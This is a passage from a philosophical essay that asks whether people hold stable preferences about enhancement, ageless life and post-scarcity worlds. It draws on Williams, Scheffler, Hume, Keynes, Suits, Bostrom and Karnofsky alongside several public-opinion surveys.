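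Neither critic has to claim that people currently have the right amount of intelligence. Habermas's complaint would apply to a designed child even if another child got exactly the same genes by chance. To describe a world in enough detail for him to rank it, we would have to say how people got their abilities as well as what those abilities are. An interviewer who asks only whether it would be good if people were cleverer leaves out what both critics care about most.

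### Which traits people want to keep

In four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people about drugs that would improve various social, emotional and cognitive abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they regarded as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. This difference suggests that their reluctance was not simply a dislike of change. Their judgments of how morally acceptable an enhancement was strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

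This pattern fits Cohen's idea better than a general resistance to change, because people seem to be protecting something in particular. But the preference for improving less fundamental traits disappeared when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they already were, instead of enhancing them into something more. People also became more interested in improving a fundamental trait.

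People may have had no firm view about whether a drug for social comfort would change who they were, and taken one from the slogan. A shy person could see shyness as part of their character or as something that hides it. Or people may have thought the slogans described different effects, in which case it was reasonable to answer differently. Either way, they may have had a quite stable wish to remain themselves but an unstable idea of what that involved.

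In surveys, public opinion depends heavily on the kind of enhancement. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and 31% weren't sure. Opinion was more evenly divided on editing babies' genes to greatly reduce their risk of serious disease, with 30% considering it good, 30% bad, and 39% unsure. Among philosophers, PhilPeople's survey found that 64% considered human genetic engineering permissible and 19% impermissible, although the question didn't specify a purpose.

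Many of Pew's respondents seem to have objected to features of the implant other than greater intelligence. It would be more acceptable, 59% said, if people could turn its effects on and off, and 53% said the same if it didn't require surgery. In a more recent online poll of Americans, funded by a private individual, 42% favoured improving everyone's cognitive abilities and 19% were opposed. In the same poll, 23% favoured a cheap, painless and safe way for people to change their appearance however they liked, and 37% were opposed. The results differed by at most one percentage point between a version that mentioned looking like a celebrity and one that mentioned height, body type and facial features. This is some evidence of a stable attitude, though both versions asked people to judge a change from the world they know.

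### Unable to rank, or unwilling to move

People whose answers depend on where they start may still have a preference between the two lives, as part of a complete ranking that includes the move itself. Suppose a person values life in reality at *r* and life in the machine at *m*, and being moved from either to the other reduces the value of their new life by *c*. This reduction includes whatever they would lose by leaving, along with any dislike of change. If they start in reality, they will stay unless *m* − *c* is greater than *r*. If they start in the machine, they will stay unless *r* − *c* is greater than *m*. So they will stay in both cases whenever the difference between *r* and *m* is no greater than *c*.

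Such a person isn't inconsistent. They may be certain that reality is better, but not by enough to justify the upheaval. A person who can't rank the two lives could also stay where they are, because they see no reason to leave. De Brigard's figures fit both descriptions.

Choices that don't involve a move could help to separate people who merely dislike being moved from people who have no ranking. Someone who merely dislikes being moved should be able to say which life would be better for a child not yet born, and should give the same answer a month later to a differently worded question. Someone with no ranking should hesitate or change their answer. Weijers asked each student only once, so we can't tell from his figures whether nearly everyone on both sides had a firm view, or whether many of the 54.5% who recommended the machine to Boris would have said the opposite the next day. An experimenter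 would need to ask the same people several times and let them answer "I can't say".

Another approach is to measure how strongly people resist moving from one life to another. An experimenter could ask how much better the machine would have to be before a person would leave reality for it, and how much better reality would have to be before the same person, imagining a life begun in the machine, would leave the machine. If the model above is right, the first amount is *r* − *m* + *c* and the second is *m* − *r* + *c*, so they add up to 2*c* whatever the person thinks of the two lives. The experimenter could then ask the same questions about two ordinary lives, such as living in one of two countries, where moving would mean a similar break with family and friends. If people only dislike being moved, the two totals should be about the same. If the total for the machine is much larger, people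 have some reason to stay besides the upheaval, and one explanation would be that they have no ranking of the two lives. The experimenter would have to vary any starting figures, because these can sway people's answers, as they did in the experiments with noise.

Researchers could turn the water-supply story about enhancement into an experiment. They could tell two groups that the therapy has a long record of safety, then ask one group about the therapy and the poison, and the other about the same gain in intelligence with no chemical involved. If the first group welcomed the higher intelligence and the second rejected it, the second group would be objecting to making the change rather than to the resulting world. If answers in both groups varied with the wording, people probably had no settled view of that world before they were asked.

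## Living without ageing or a fixed end

A treatment that stopped ageing would remove the limit of about eighty years on people's lives, which drugs that improved memory or mood would leave in place. Some philosophers think that much of what people care about depends on this limit. If they are right, people who say they would like to live forever may have misjudged what such a life would contain.

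### Elina Makropulos

Bernard Williams, who devised the stories about the brain-swapping machine, made the best-known case against endless life in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42. Three hundred years later she is bored, cold and indifferent to other people. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

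Williams thought that death is bad for anyone, whatever their age, who still has what he calls categorical desires, which are desires that give a person a reason to go on living. Someone who wants to finish a book or see her children grow up has such a reason, because she has to be alive to do either. Wanting dinner tonight doesn't usually supply one, because most people want it only on the assumption that they will be alive tonight. It might therefore seem that a person who never ran out of categorical desires should want to live forever.

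Williams argues that everyone would eventually run out of things to live for. He says endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is the same person who wanted it, and if the later life suits the aims that made them want to go on. If Elina's character stays the same, only so many meaningful things can happen to a woman like her, and after 300 years they have all happened. If her character keeps changing, she can always find something new to live for and so avoids boredom. But at 42 she wanted to continue for the sake of her own projects, and the survival of a distant successor who cares about none of them doesn't give her what she wanted. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) describes the danger Williams has in mind as indifference to the world and to oneself, which is supposedly so bad that it would be better to die first.

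### Pleasures that don't run out

According to Hauskeller, most of Williams's critics reject this argument. One of them, the philosopher John Martin Fischer, distinguishes pleasures that people have no need to repeat from those they can enjoy again and again in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can overcome a fear of heights has no need to climb it again. But people can keep enjoying good meals, music, sex and prayer if they leave enough time in between. Fischer thinks an endless life with a sensible mix of repeatable pleasures need not become tedious. He also thinks it is unfair to demand that such a life never be boring, since people put up with dull stretches in ordinary lives.

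Repeatable pleasures seem able to give some people a reason to stay alive, though a defender of Williams could say that they seldom do, as the example of dinner suggests. A violinist may live for playing the violin, and she wants to keep playing, not to finish. We don't know whether a desire like hers could last a thousand years. That is a question about psychology, and the answer probably differs from one person to another.

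The other half of the dilemma also has a problem, because people's characters already change a great deal in a normal lifetime. A ten-year-old who lives for football may become an adult who never thinks about it, but this doesn't mean that the child has no reason to want to grow up. Perhaps people can have reason to want a future in which their character changes, as long as each change comes about through experience and reflection. This is less reassuring over a thousand years, because a person who would approve of each change when it happened could still be appalled if they knew the final result at the start.

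Even if Williams is right that the distant successor would not share Elina's present aims, she would only lack a particular reason to want the successor's life, not have a reason to prevent it. Boredom could make endless life worse than death. A change of character seems to be a much weaker objection, because it only makes the later centuries matter less to her now.

### Values that depend on a limit

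In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler makes an objection that would apply even to people who never got bored. He argues that valuing things involves deciding which of them deserve our limited time. A woman who spends ten years training as a surgeon gives up other things she could have done. If her time were unlimited, she could eventually do everything and would have little need to decide what mattered most. Scheffler also argues that people understand a life as passing through stages, such as childhood and old age, and that health, safety and risk mean what they do because people can fall ill and die. He doubts that beings who faced none of this would value things as we do.

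But people can run out of time for something without dying. A child is four years old for only one year, however long her parents live, and a father who spends that year abroad will miss it. Scheffler's argument is more convincing about things that can wait, such as learning the cello. An ageless person could put it off for centuries, and might never care enough to start.

Martha Nussbaum once defended a similar view about virtues. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), she compared human beings with the Greek gods, who cannot risk their lives and so cannot be courageous in the way a soldier can. She thought that friendship, justice and parents' love for their children would also change if people couldn't die, because they respond to people's vulnerability. She came to doubt the argument in *The Damage of Death* (2013), because people who couldn't die could still suffer pain and loss, and could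 face them well or badly.

Losing a virtue also may not make life worse. Before anaesthetics, patients needed great fortitude during surgery, but hardly anyone wants to give up anaesthetics to restore that fortitude. Courage in the face of death might likewise be an excellent response to a bad situation, and ageless people might develop other virtues, such as patience with someone they have known for 500 years. They would probably be satisfied with the exchange, but this wouldn't prove that it was a good one, because they could be biased towards the life they know, just as people today may be.

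### Being able to stop

A person who doesn't age can still die. Suppose someone who had stopped ageing faced a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fatal accident or infection. They would live about another thousand years on average, and would have an even chance of dying within 693 years. They could still risk their life for a friend, and would have more years to lose. Nussbaum's original argument therefore applies to people who can't be killed, but hardly to people who just don't age. Scheffler's argument also loses some of its force, because an ageless person's time would be long and uncertain but not unlimited.

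Elina could also choose to die, and Williams thought she was fortunate in this. His argument gives people a reason to want that option, but no reason to want to die at eighty. Anyone who had it would have to endure boredom only until they chose to die. But a life that could never be ended might become miserable forever, and even a small chance of that could be reason enough to refuse it.

Even with the right to stop, an ageless life isn't better than an ordinary one for everybody. People who die of old age never have to choose when to die, whereas an ageless person might have to explain that choice to a partner or a daughter, and might stay alive for centuries out of guilt or fear. The right to stop also doesn't fully answer Scheffler, because if the prospect of unlimited time took the urgency out of a person's first eighty years, choosing to die at eighty wouldn't restore it.

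### Living to 120

Surveys show that people's answers about longer lives depend greatly on what they think the extra years would be like. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked a sample of American adults by telephone, "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, and only 4% named an age above 120. The survey later described medical treatments that would "slow the aging process" and let the average person live to at least 120, and asked respondents whether they personally would want them. 38% said they would and 56% said they wouldn't.

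These answers can be consistent. People asked how long they would like to live may imagine the usual decline, and 90 is a sensible answer for someone who expects to be frail by then. The treatments slow that decline, so they could appeal even to someone with no particular wish to reach 120. But the interviewers didn't promise good health. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that medical scientists would offer the treatments before fully understanding their effects on health, and many of them may have pictured the treatments as quite dangerous.

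When Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?", the median was again 90, and 5% named an age above 120. Answers to the open question are thus more consistent than the psychologists' question about constructed preferences might lead us to expect. They suggest that Americans have a steady view of how long a normal life should last, but they are little guide to what Americans think of a life without ageing, which neither wording mentions.

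*Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of 1,000 people that specified what health they would have. Respondents were asked whether they wished to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely in three situations, though the article doesn't give the exact question. When people would keep a youthful mind or a youthful body, but not both, 65.3% chose 85. When they would keep both, 79.7% chose at least 120, and 42% of the whole sample wanted to live indefinitely.

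The contrast is partly due to the comparison Donner and colleagues chose. Keeping a youthful body without a youthful mind sounds like centuries of dementia, which is worse than the vague prospect Pew offered. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, the researchers compared guaranteed health with no guarantee. The share who wanted to live to at least 120 was 74.4% with the guarantee and 57.4% without it. That gap of 17 percentage points is large, but it suggests that health doesn't explain all of the difference between this research and Pew's. The respondents also came from online panels and chose from a short list of ages, so someone who wanted to live to 100 had to pick 85 or 120.

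About 70% of those who had chosen to live to 85 when only their mind or only their body would stay youthful switched to at least 120 when both would. We would expect this from people who knew they cared about health and applied that preference to a new case. A fifth of the sample chose 85 even with complete youthfulness, which would mean dying with the mind and body of a young adult. Some of them may value a life of the usual length for its own sake. Others may not have accepted that they would stay young, like the students who refused Nozick's machine because they doubted it would work.

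### Living forever

Questions about living forever get more varied answers, even within one country. In the UK, Theos/Faraday's *Science & Religion* (2022) asked 5,153 people whether they agreed with the statement "I would like to live forever if scientists were able to engineer it". 19% agreed and 60% disagreed. An undated YouGov poll, reported in *Will it be possible to live forever?*, told Britons that they would stop ageing, could choose their body's age and would keep their mental abilities. In that poll, 41% were in favour and 42% were against.

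The promise of health may not explain the earlier result, because another YouGov poll included a similar promise and got a very different one. According to YouGov's *One in six Britons want to live forever* (2018), only 17% wanted to live forever even if ageing stopped and good health was guaranteed, and 40% didn't want to reach 100. One explanation is that some people want a much longer life but not an endless one. The advocacy website Lifespan.io reports in *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* that when YouGov offered about 1,200 people that option, without promising health, 42% took it, 19% chose to live forever and 23% wanted no more than a normal lifespan. We can't predict how people like these 42% would answer if they could only say yes or no to living forever.

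Whether people want to stop ageing also depends on the age at which they would stop. Barnett and Helphrey (2021), in *Who wants to live forever?*, surveyed 911 adults, including 46 they classed as "older-old". About 33% would take a pill to live forever at their current age, 42% wouldn't and 25% were unsure, according to Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill*. More would consider the pill if they were younger.

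The most favourable answers came from the privately funded online poll that also asked Americans about cognitive enhancement. When offered the chance "to live forever in perfect health and youth", with the option of changing their mind if they got bored, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% weren't sure. Philosophers were nearly as divided as the Britons offered a youthful body. PhilPeople reports that 45% of 1,113 would choose immortality and 41% wouldn't. The question they were asked didn't specify whether an immortal person would age or could choose to die, and philosophers who have read Williams may be especially likely to assume the worst.

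### New options and new descriptions

Most of these differences in wording change what people are choosing between. A person could reasonably care about good health, a way out, a body of a different age or a limit of 150 years, so someone who accepts one version and rejects another may still have a consistent ranking. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (2026) found that 61% of 1,000 Americans would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could. It also found that 64% would accept a shorter life free from decline rather than a longer one with frailty. Both answers make sense for people who want to avoid decline and care less about the number of years.

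Some apparent inconsistencies can also be explained. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, 25.7% of respondents chose living indefinitely from a list, while 23.7% chose an extra 100 youthful years. The researchers saw some inconsistency in this, since anyone who lives indefinitely also gets the 100 years. But respondents could select several answers, and someone who had already ticked "indefinitely" may have seen no need to tick the smaller offer.

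Pairs of questions that describe the same future in different words are harder to find, but the online poll came close to providing one. The question was originally going to tell people that they could die at any time, but the polling company objected, so it said only that they could change their mind. In practice these mean the same thing, because the only way to stop living forever is to die. With the softer wording, 66% accepted. If far fewer would have accepted with the original wording, many of them were responding to the words. The poll didn't test the original wording, so we don't know how firm the 66% is.

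In the same poll, people's main worries about living forever were overpopulation and inequality, but the results barely changed when respondents were told to assume that both problems had been solved. Perhaps people named these worries because they sounded respectable. Or they may have answered only for themselves, since one person living forever wouldn't cause overpopulation.

### With health, company and a way out

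Many people who reject a longer life seem to be rejecting frailty, and much of the disagreement disappears once they are told what their health would be. Others may be thinking of someone who wants to die and can't. Elina's loneliness complicates the question further, because everyone around her grew old while she did not. Respondents to the online poll weren't told whether their partners and children would have the same choice. A mother who refuses to outlive her children might gladly live for centuries with them, so we couldn't infer from her refusal how she ranks a world in which nobody ages.

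When everyone in a society lives longer, the number of children also becomes an issue. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 members of the British public chose between possible future worlds. By 69% to 31%, they preferred a world of 2 million people who live to 100 to a world of 64 million who live to 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. Support for longer lives weakened at about 150 years, and only 52% preferred the world of 2 million when its people lived to 200. As with the students' advice about Boris, such an even split could reflect either firm opposing views or guesswork.

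A person might refuse an ageless, healthy life with the people they love, even if they could end it whenever they liked. They might want a life with a shape and an expected end, as Scheffler thinks people do. They might feel, like Williams, that whoever was alive in a thousand years would have nothing to do with them. Or they might think a world with few children is worse, however happy the adults are. People who picture the facts the same way can still disagree about these reasons, and more information about the treatment wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

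Describing the same offer a year at a time could show how settled such a refusal is. A man who wants to die at 90 can imagine being 90, healthy and among friends, and say whether he would like one more year. He can then ask himself the same question at 91, and so on. If he would always take the extra year, he would in effect choose the indefinite life he turned down. He might explain that he wants an end he can't postpone because he knows he would keep postponing it. That would be a coherent preference for a fixed limit. But if he just finds the offer attractive a year at a time and repellent as a whole, it is doubtful that he ranks it either above or below an ordinary life.

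## A world without scarcity or necessary work

People who didn't age would still have to earn a living, century after century, unless machines removed the need. "Post-scarcity" can mean several things. Goods might be so plentiful that nobody lacks food, housing or medicine, while people still have to teach children and nurse the sick. Machines might take over all necessary work, including teaching and nursing, and leave people free to paint or climb mountains. Or machines might also do everything better than people, including the things people do for their own sake. Someone could welcome plentiful goods but dread being outclassed at everything, so an answer about "post-scarcity" means little unless the interviewer has specified which of these worlds they mean.

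### Hume on justice

Some values seem to make sense only where goods are scarce. In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined that nature gave everyone more than they could want, without any labour. There would then be no point in dividing goods up, or in calling a piece of fruit one's own, since anyone who lost it could reach out for another just as good. Hume concluded that nobody would ever have thought of property, or of the virtue of respecting it. He pointed out that people already leave air unowned, and also land where there is more than the inhabitants can use.

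Extreme scarcity also makes justice useless. After a shipwreck, Hume thought, survivors may seize whatever will save them without asking who owns it. Justice is therefore useful only when there is enough for people to live on but not enough for everyone to take what they like.

Hume's point, which he also makes in a passage quoted in *Justice and Property*, is that abundance makes justice useless. That would abolish a virtue, but it isn't in itself an argument against abundance, because a world with no use for justice isn't unjust. Someone who ranks a scarce world with fair shares above one with unfair shares could consistently rank a world of abundance above both, below both or between them. If they care about fair shares because unfair ones leave people hungry, they have no reason to miss justice when nobody is hungry. But if they think fair dealing makes a world better in itself, they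 have some reason to prefer the scarce world where people practise it.

But Hume was mainly discussing property and promises. Even with unlimited food, people could imprison an innocent person or rig an election, and only one house would have the best view of the bay. People would need justice in such cases no matter how many goods they had.

### Generosity, thrift, achievement and being needed

Hume expected every other social virtue to flourish in his imaginary world, but his own reasoning makes this doubtful for generosity. Giving a hungry stranger half of one's lunch is generous because the giver goes without and the stranger needs the food, and neither would be true if both could have any lunch they liked. Generosity with time would survive, because someone who spends an evening listening to a friend's troubles can't use that time for anything else.

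Thrift would mostly become pointless. Someone who saves string to save money would have no reason to do so once string is free. But some people hate waste even when it costs nothing, and they might find abundance distasteful.

Achievement depends more on difficulty than on scarcity. People run marathons although a car could cover the distance faster. But a researcher looking for a cure wants the disease gone, and if a machine will find the cure tonight, her search contributes nothing to that goal.

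The wish to be needed conflicts with abundance most directly. A nurse who wants her patients to recover gets what she wants from a machine that heals them faster, but if she also wants them to depend on her, the machine takes that away, and she can have it back only if they lack something. Still, people can need a particular person and not just a service, as when a child wants her father to read the bedtime story even though a machine would read it better.

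### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years. Once people no longer had to struggle for a living, humanity would face its "permanent problem" of how to use its leisure well. Keynes dreaded this, because he thought that evolution had shaped people for the struggle to survive, and that most of the idle rich of his day had failed disastrously at living without it. He expected people to need some work to be content, and suggested that three hours a day would be enough for most.

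Keynes also expected morals to change. He thought people admired the pursuit of wealth only because it helped build up capital, and would come to see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". People who no longer had reason to work for themselves would still have reason to work for others in need.

Rich countries are about as wealthy as Keynes forecast, but without the leisure he expected. People with jobs still work about 40 hours a week on average (Project Syndicate, 2014). This doesn't show that they prefer long hours, since few employers offer a fifteen-hour week at a good wage. Keynes also distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by being better off than others. Someone who wants the biggest house in the street gains nothing when every house doubles in size, so no quantity of goods would end scarcity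 for them.

### Suits and the carpenter

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people who needed nothing would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), as quoted in The Marginalian (2026), he calls playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a rule against it because the rule makes golf possible.

Nothing is scarce in Suits's Utopia, including goods, knowledge and love. A carpenter could have robots build a house at once, but insists on hammering in every nail himself. According to Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*, this makes his carpentry a game. Suits also thought art would disappear, because it deals with frustrations, fears and moral dilemmas that nobody in Utopia would have.

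In *Are there really games in Utopia?*, Erspamer and Ridge (2021) argue that Suits's own definitions rule out games in Utopia. A game must have rules that make players use less efficient means. Suits defines efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource, and in Utopia no resource is limited. No means is therefore less efficient than any other, so nobody can play a game.

Suits might reply that games create their own scarcity, as poker does by limiting the number of aces. Erspamer and Ridge answer that this limit doesn't rule out a more efficient way of winning, because a player who breaks the rules hasn't won. They suggest using a definition from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which players accept the rules because they want a difficult activity, and a hole-in-one is difficult no matter how many golf balls there are. This seems to fix the problem without changing Suits's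 picture much.

The worry that a chosen obstacle can't replace a real need is harder to answer. A lifeguard who drags a swimmer out of the sea, and then learns that it was a drill, may feel he achieved less than he thought, though he swam just as well. Suits himself feared that people who find meaning only in useful work would consider a life of games so futile that it would destroy them.

Games can still make people need each other. If the rules forbid robots, a football team needs its human goalkeeper. Her teammates really depend on her, but only because everyone has agreed not to use robots. That might satisfy someone who likes belonging to a team, but not someone who wants to save lives.

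### When machines do everything better

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that we should welcome the end of most paid work, because many jobs are bad for the people who do them. But he worries that machines will also take over the problems people find worth solving outside work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) mentions his concern about an "achievement gap", in which people lose the challenges that make work fulfilling. On this view, an achievement requires a person to bring about something worthwhile through their own skill and effort, so someone who merely tells a machine to cure a disease deserves little credit for the cure.

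Danaher's preferred solution, which draws on Suits, is for people to develop their skills in games and virtual worlds, where it wouldn't matter that machines had solved the world's practical problems. This preserves the effort but gives up much of what made the result worthwhile. For example, a mathematician who wants to discover something nobody knows won't do so by solving a puzzle whose answer a machine has already found.

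*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses a similar fear, which it attributes to the academic Gregory Conti, that AI will destroy people's opportunities for meaningful achievement. It replies that AI may also inspire ambitious people to reach new heights in science and art. That is plausible as long as people working with machines can do more than machines can alone, but it doesn't address the fear in a world where human help adds nothing.

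Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the article on the reversal test, imagines such a world in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He points out that much of people's leisure, like their jobs, would lose its purpose. People would have no practical reason to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains. He thinks they could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set purposes for themselves or each other, and keep up traditions that require human participation.

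Purposes that people invent just to have one can seem contrived. Suppose a woman asks her friend to knit her a scarf only to give him something to do. She doesn't need the scarf, and he might lose interest if he found out. But if she wants a scarf that he has made, no machine can supply it. People could therefore still be needed in Bostrom's world, as long as they still want things from particular people.

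### Robots, magic and ten times the money

In *My hobby*, a post about "running deranged surveys", the blogger nablatheta reports asking Americans directly about abundance. The questions were part of the same privately funded poll that asked about living forever. Its respondents answer online polls in return for gift cards, and nablatheta weighted the results to match census figures on characteristics such as age and income. The polling company's terms of service forbid customers to name it alongside their results. Each response to a question cost 23 cents, and samples ranged from about 200 to 500 people.

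The original question asked whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still enjoy a high quality of life, with robots doing anything people didn't want to do. Only 51% were in favour. Nablatheta had expected at least 80%, and suspected the robots had reminded people of AI taking jobs, so a second version explained that the goods came from magic and that nobody lost anything. Support fell, so nablatheta tried a third version, in which everyone earned ten times as much after inflation.

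| Version | In favour | Opposed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do unwanted work | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Goods appear by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The margin of error for a figure near 50% is about seven points with 200 respondents and about four with 500. The drop from 51% to 38% is therefore probably real, but the difference between 38% and 39% is well within the margin of error.

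One of several explanations suggested by readers of the post was that people distrust anything that sounds too good to be true, and reject the offer without judging the world it describes. This would explain why the magic scenario was less popular than the robot one. But most respondents had accepted eternal youth, which is surely harder to believe in than a pay rise. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the youth question asked what respondents would choose for themselves, while the abundance questions asked what would be good for everyone. Someone could want to stop working but doubt that other people would cope without work.

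Another explanation, that people are attached to work, may account for some of the opposition to the other versions, but not for why so few people favoured more money. If it were the whole explanation, the income question should have had the most support, since it didn't say anyone would stop working, but it had 12 points less support than the version with robots.

Some readers thought respondents feared side effects, such as addiction, idleness or social collapse. This explanation fits the results from all three versions, but it would fit almost any result, because people can imagine side effects of anything. A better test would ask respondents to assume that a particular fear was unfounded, as nablatheta did when asking about living forever.

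Keynes's idea of relative needs may explain the answers to the income question better. If everyone earns ten times as much, nobody's rank changes, so people who care mainly about their position have no reason to call the world better or worse. Others may have assumed that prices would rise too, although the question ruled that out. The three versions differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

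### Jobs or an income

Larger polls have asked about work instead of abundance. In late 2025, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Chan and colleagues report that 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to welcome the chance to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them did.

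The robots in Nablatheta's question did much the same work, but that scenario drew twice as much support as opposition. Its wording emphasized freedom and included a guarantee of a high quality of life, whereas the Blue Rose wording raised dignity and purpose. Many people may be able to see the same world as either freedom or unemployment, with no settled view of which matters more. Alternatively, respondents to the two questions may have made different assumptions about who would be poor.

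In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% of 6,594 people wanted the government to respond to job losses from AI mainly by creating well-paid jobs, and 17% mainly by giving people money. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses that report as Democratic Party messaging, and the Blue Rose report's final slides do promote political videos that increase support for Democrats. But other pollsters have also found a preference for jobs. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, carried out with the non-profit Windfall Trust. In that survey, 52% preferred a world of guaranteed jobs, 39% preferred guaranteed income, and 9% had no preference (TIME, 2026).

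Gina Neff, a researcher at Cambridge, told TIME that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in the AI economy providing a stable income. If she is right, some of those who chose jobs did so because they saw work as the safer source of income. They might answer differently about a world where nobody could cut off their income.

Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters what people should do for a living and for a sense of purpose if AI does more of the work. Nearly 1,000 answered in their own words. They most often suggested work that calls for human presence and judgment, such as nursing, teaching and therapy. Others recommended skilled trades. These respondents were looking for work that machines would leave to people, so their answers don't show how they would rank a world with no such work.

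### People who can already stop working

Many people already live without needing a wage. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind review research on several such groups. In studies from the United States and Sweden, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working, though many Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours. People seem to underestimate how many winners keep working. In several polls before 2013, Gallup found that 39% to 44% of American workers expected to quit if they won $10 million. The comparison is rough, because most winners in the studies won less. The winners who kept working also had jobs that somebody still needed them to do, so their choices don't show that they would do useless work for its own sake.

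Retired people do less necessary work, and over 90% of those in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. The 20% to 30% who feel they had to retire fare worse. Volunteering for just an hour or two a week can give older people some of the benefits of a job.

Chan and colleagues also report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Nobody expects them to have a job anymore, so some of the misery of unemployment may come from a social norm that could disappear if nobody had to work. But most retired people can look back on a career, so we can infer little from their satisfaction about people who have never been needed.

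### Would anyone bring scarcity back?

We can test whether a value opposes abundance by asking whether the person would restore scarcity for its sake. Hardly anyone would ask a machine to leave some patients ill to give nurses work. But people may refuse because harming patients is wrong, even if they see value in nursing. The same problem arises when we ask whether people would poison the water supply to lower intelligence.

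It would be fairer to describe two future societies whose members are equally happy and live equally long, but where people in one sometimes fall ill and nurse each other, while nobody in the other falls ill. Someone who prefers the society with illness because people there need each other holds a value that conflicts with abundance. If someone values good nursing only because the sick need it, that value gives them no reason to prefer either society. Similarly, someone who wants food shared fairly only to prevent hunger has no reason to want food to be scarce.

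A third person might say that healthy people could look after each other in other ways, such as teaching, listening or playing on the same team. This person is applying the same value to substitute activities, and an interviewer should check whether those activities give them what they wanted. If they still like the healthy society after hearing that machines teach and listen better, they probably cared about being with other people. If they change their mind, they may have wanted to be useful and not noticed that the substitutes depended on others needing their help.

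A person may still have a preference about abundance when one of their values gives them no reason to want or reject it, because their other values may be enough to decide. They are more likely to be undecided if nearly everything they cared about was a response to need. For example, a man who has spent his life providing for his family may be certain that he prefers abundance to poverty, because he wants them to have all they need. But he may have no basis for choosing between spending the next fifty years among Suits's game players and spending them in Keynes's world of three-hour shifts.

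## Why readers dislike described utopias

Keynes's three-hour shifts and Suits's games belong to a long tradition of describing ideal societies. Readers often want what such a society offers without wanting to live there. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* illustrates this puzzle with *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Members work four hours a day on average, choose where they work, eat and sleep well, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis.

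Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks each of these sounds like an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles, half-hearted games of tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. Further details make it seem worse to him. Members raise children communally, treat personal thanks as taboo, and have counsellors to help them follow the "Walden Code". By then, the community reminds him of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's dystopian novel.

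Someone can consistently like every feature of a society and dislike the society as a whole. A person who approves of a four-hour working day probably imagines it in a life otherwise like their own, but Skinner's Walden Two changes work, family and manners all at once. A reader might therefore have a definite preference against Walden Two because they want more challenge or variety than it offers. They may instead distrust whoever designed the community, and so imagine a worse one than Skinner described. They may be reacting to how little they know about it. Or they may have no evaluation of the community at all, only an unease that different wording would have prevented.

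### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks readers dislike described utopias because they naturally sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict. People enjoy overcoming difficulties, many jokes are at someone's expense, and friends often become close by suffering through something together. Utopias sound homogeneous because an author who describes daily life has to pick a particular way of living, which will suit only a small fraction of readers. If everyone in the book lives that way, nobody seems to have a choice. Utopias sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

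He thinks a description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, although life is probably much better now. If so, a reader's dislike of a described world is weak evidence that it would be bad to live in. It could still be good evidence of what the reader currently prefers.

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people about utopias, some from existing books and some he wrote. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. *Visualizing Utopia* reports that single features did much better, with an end to hunger, to violent conflict, and to discrimination by race or gender each scoring at least 4.5.

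An average below 4 doesn't mean people dislike utopias. Half the respondents could love a description that the other half find mediocre. A short account of ordinary life today might not reach 4 either, so researchers could include one as a benchmark.

### Freedom and planning

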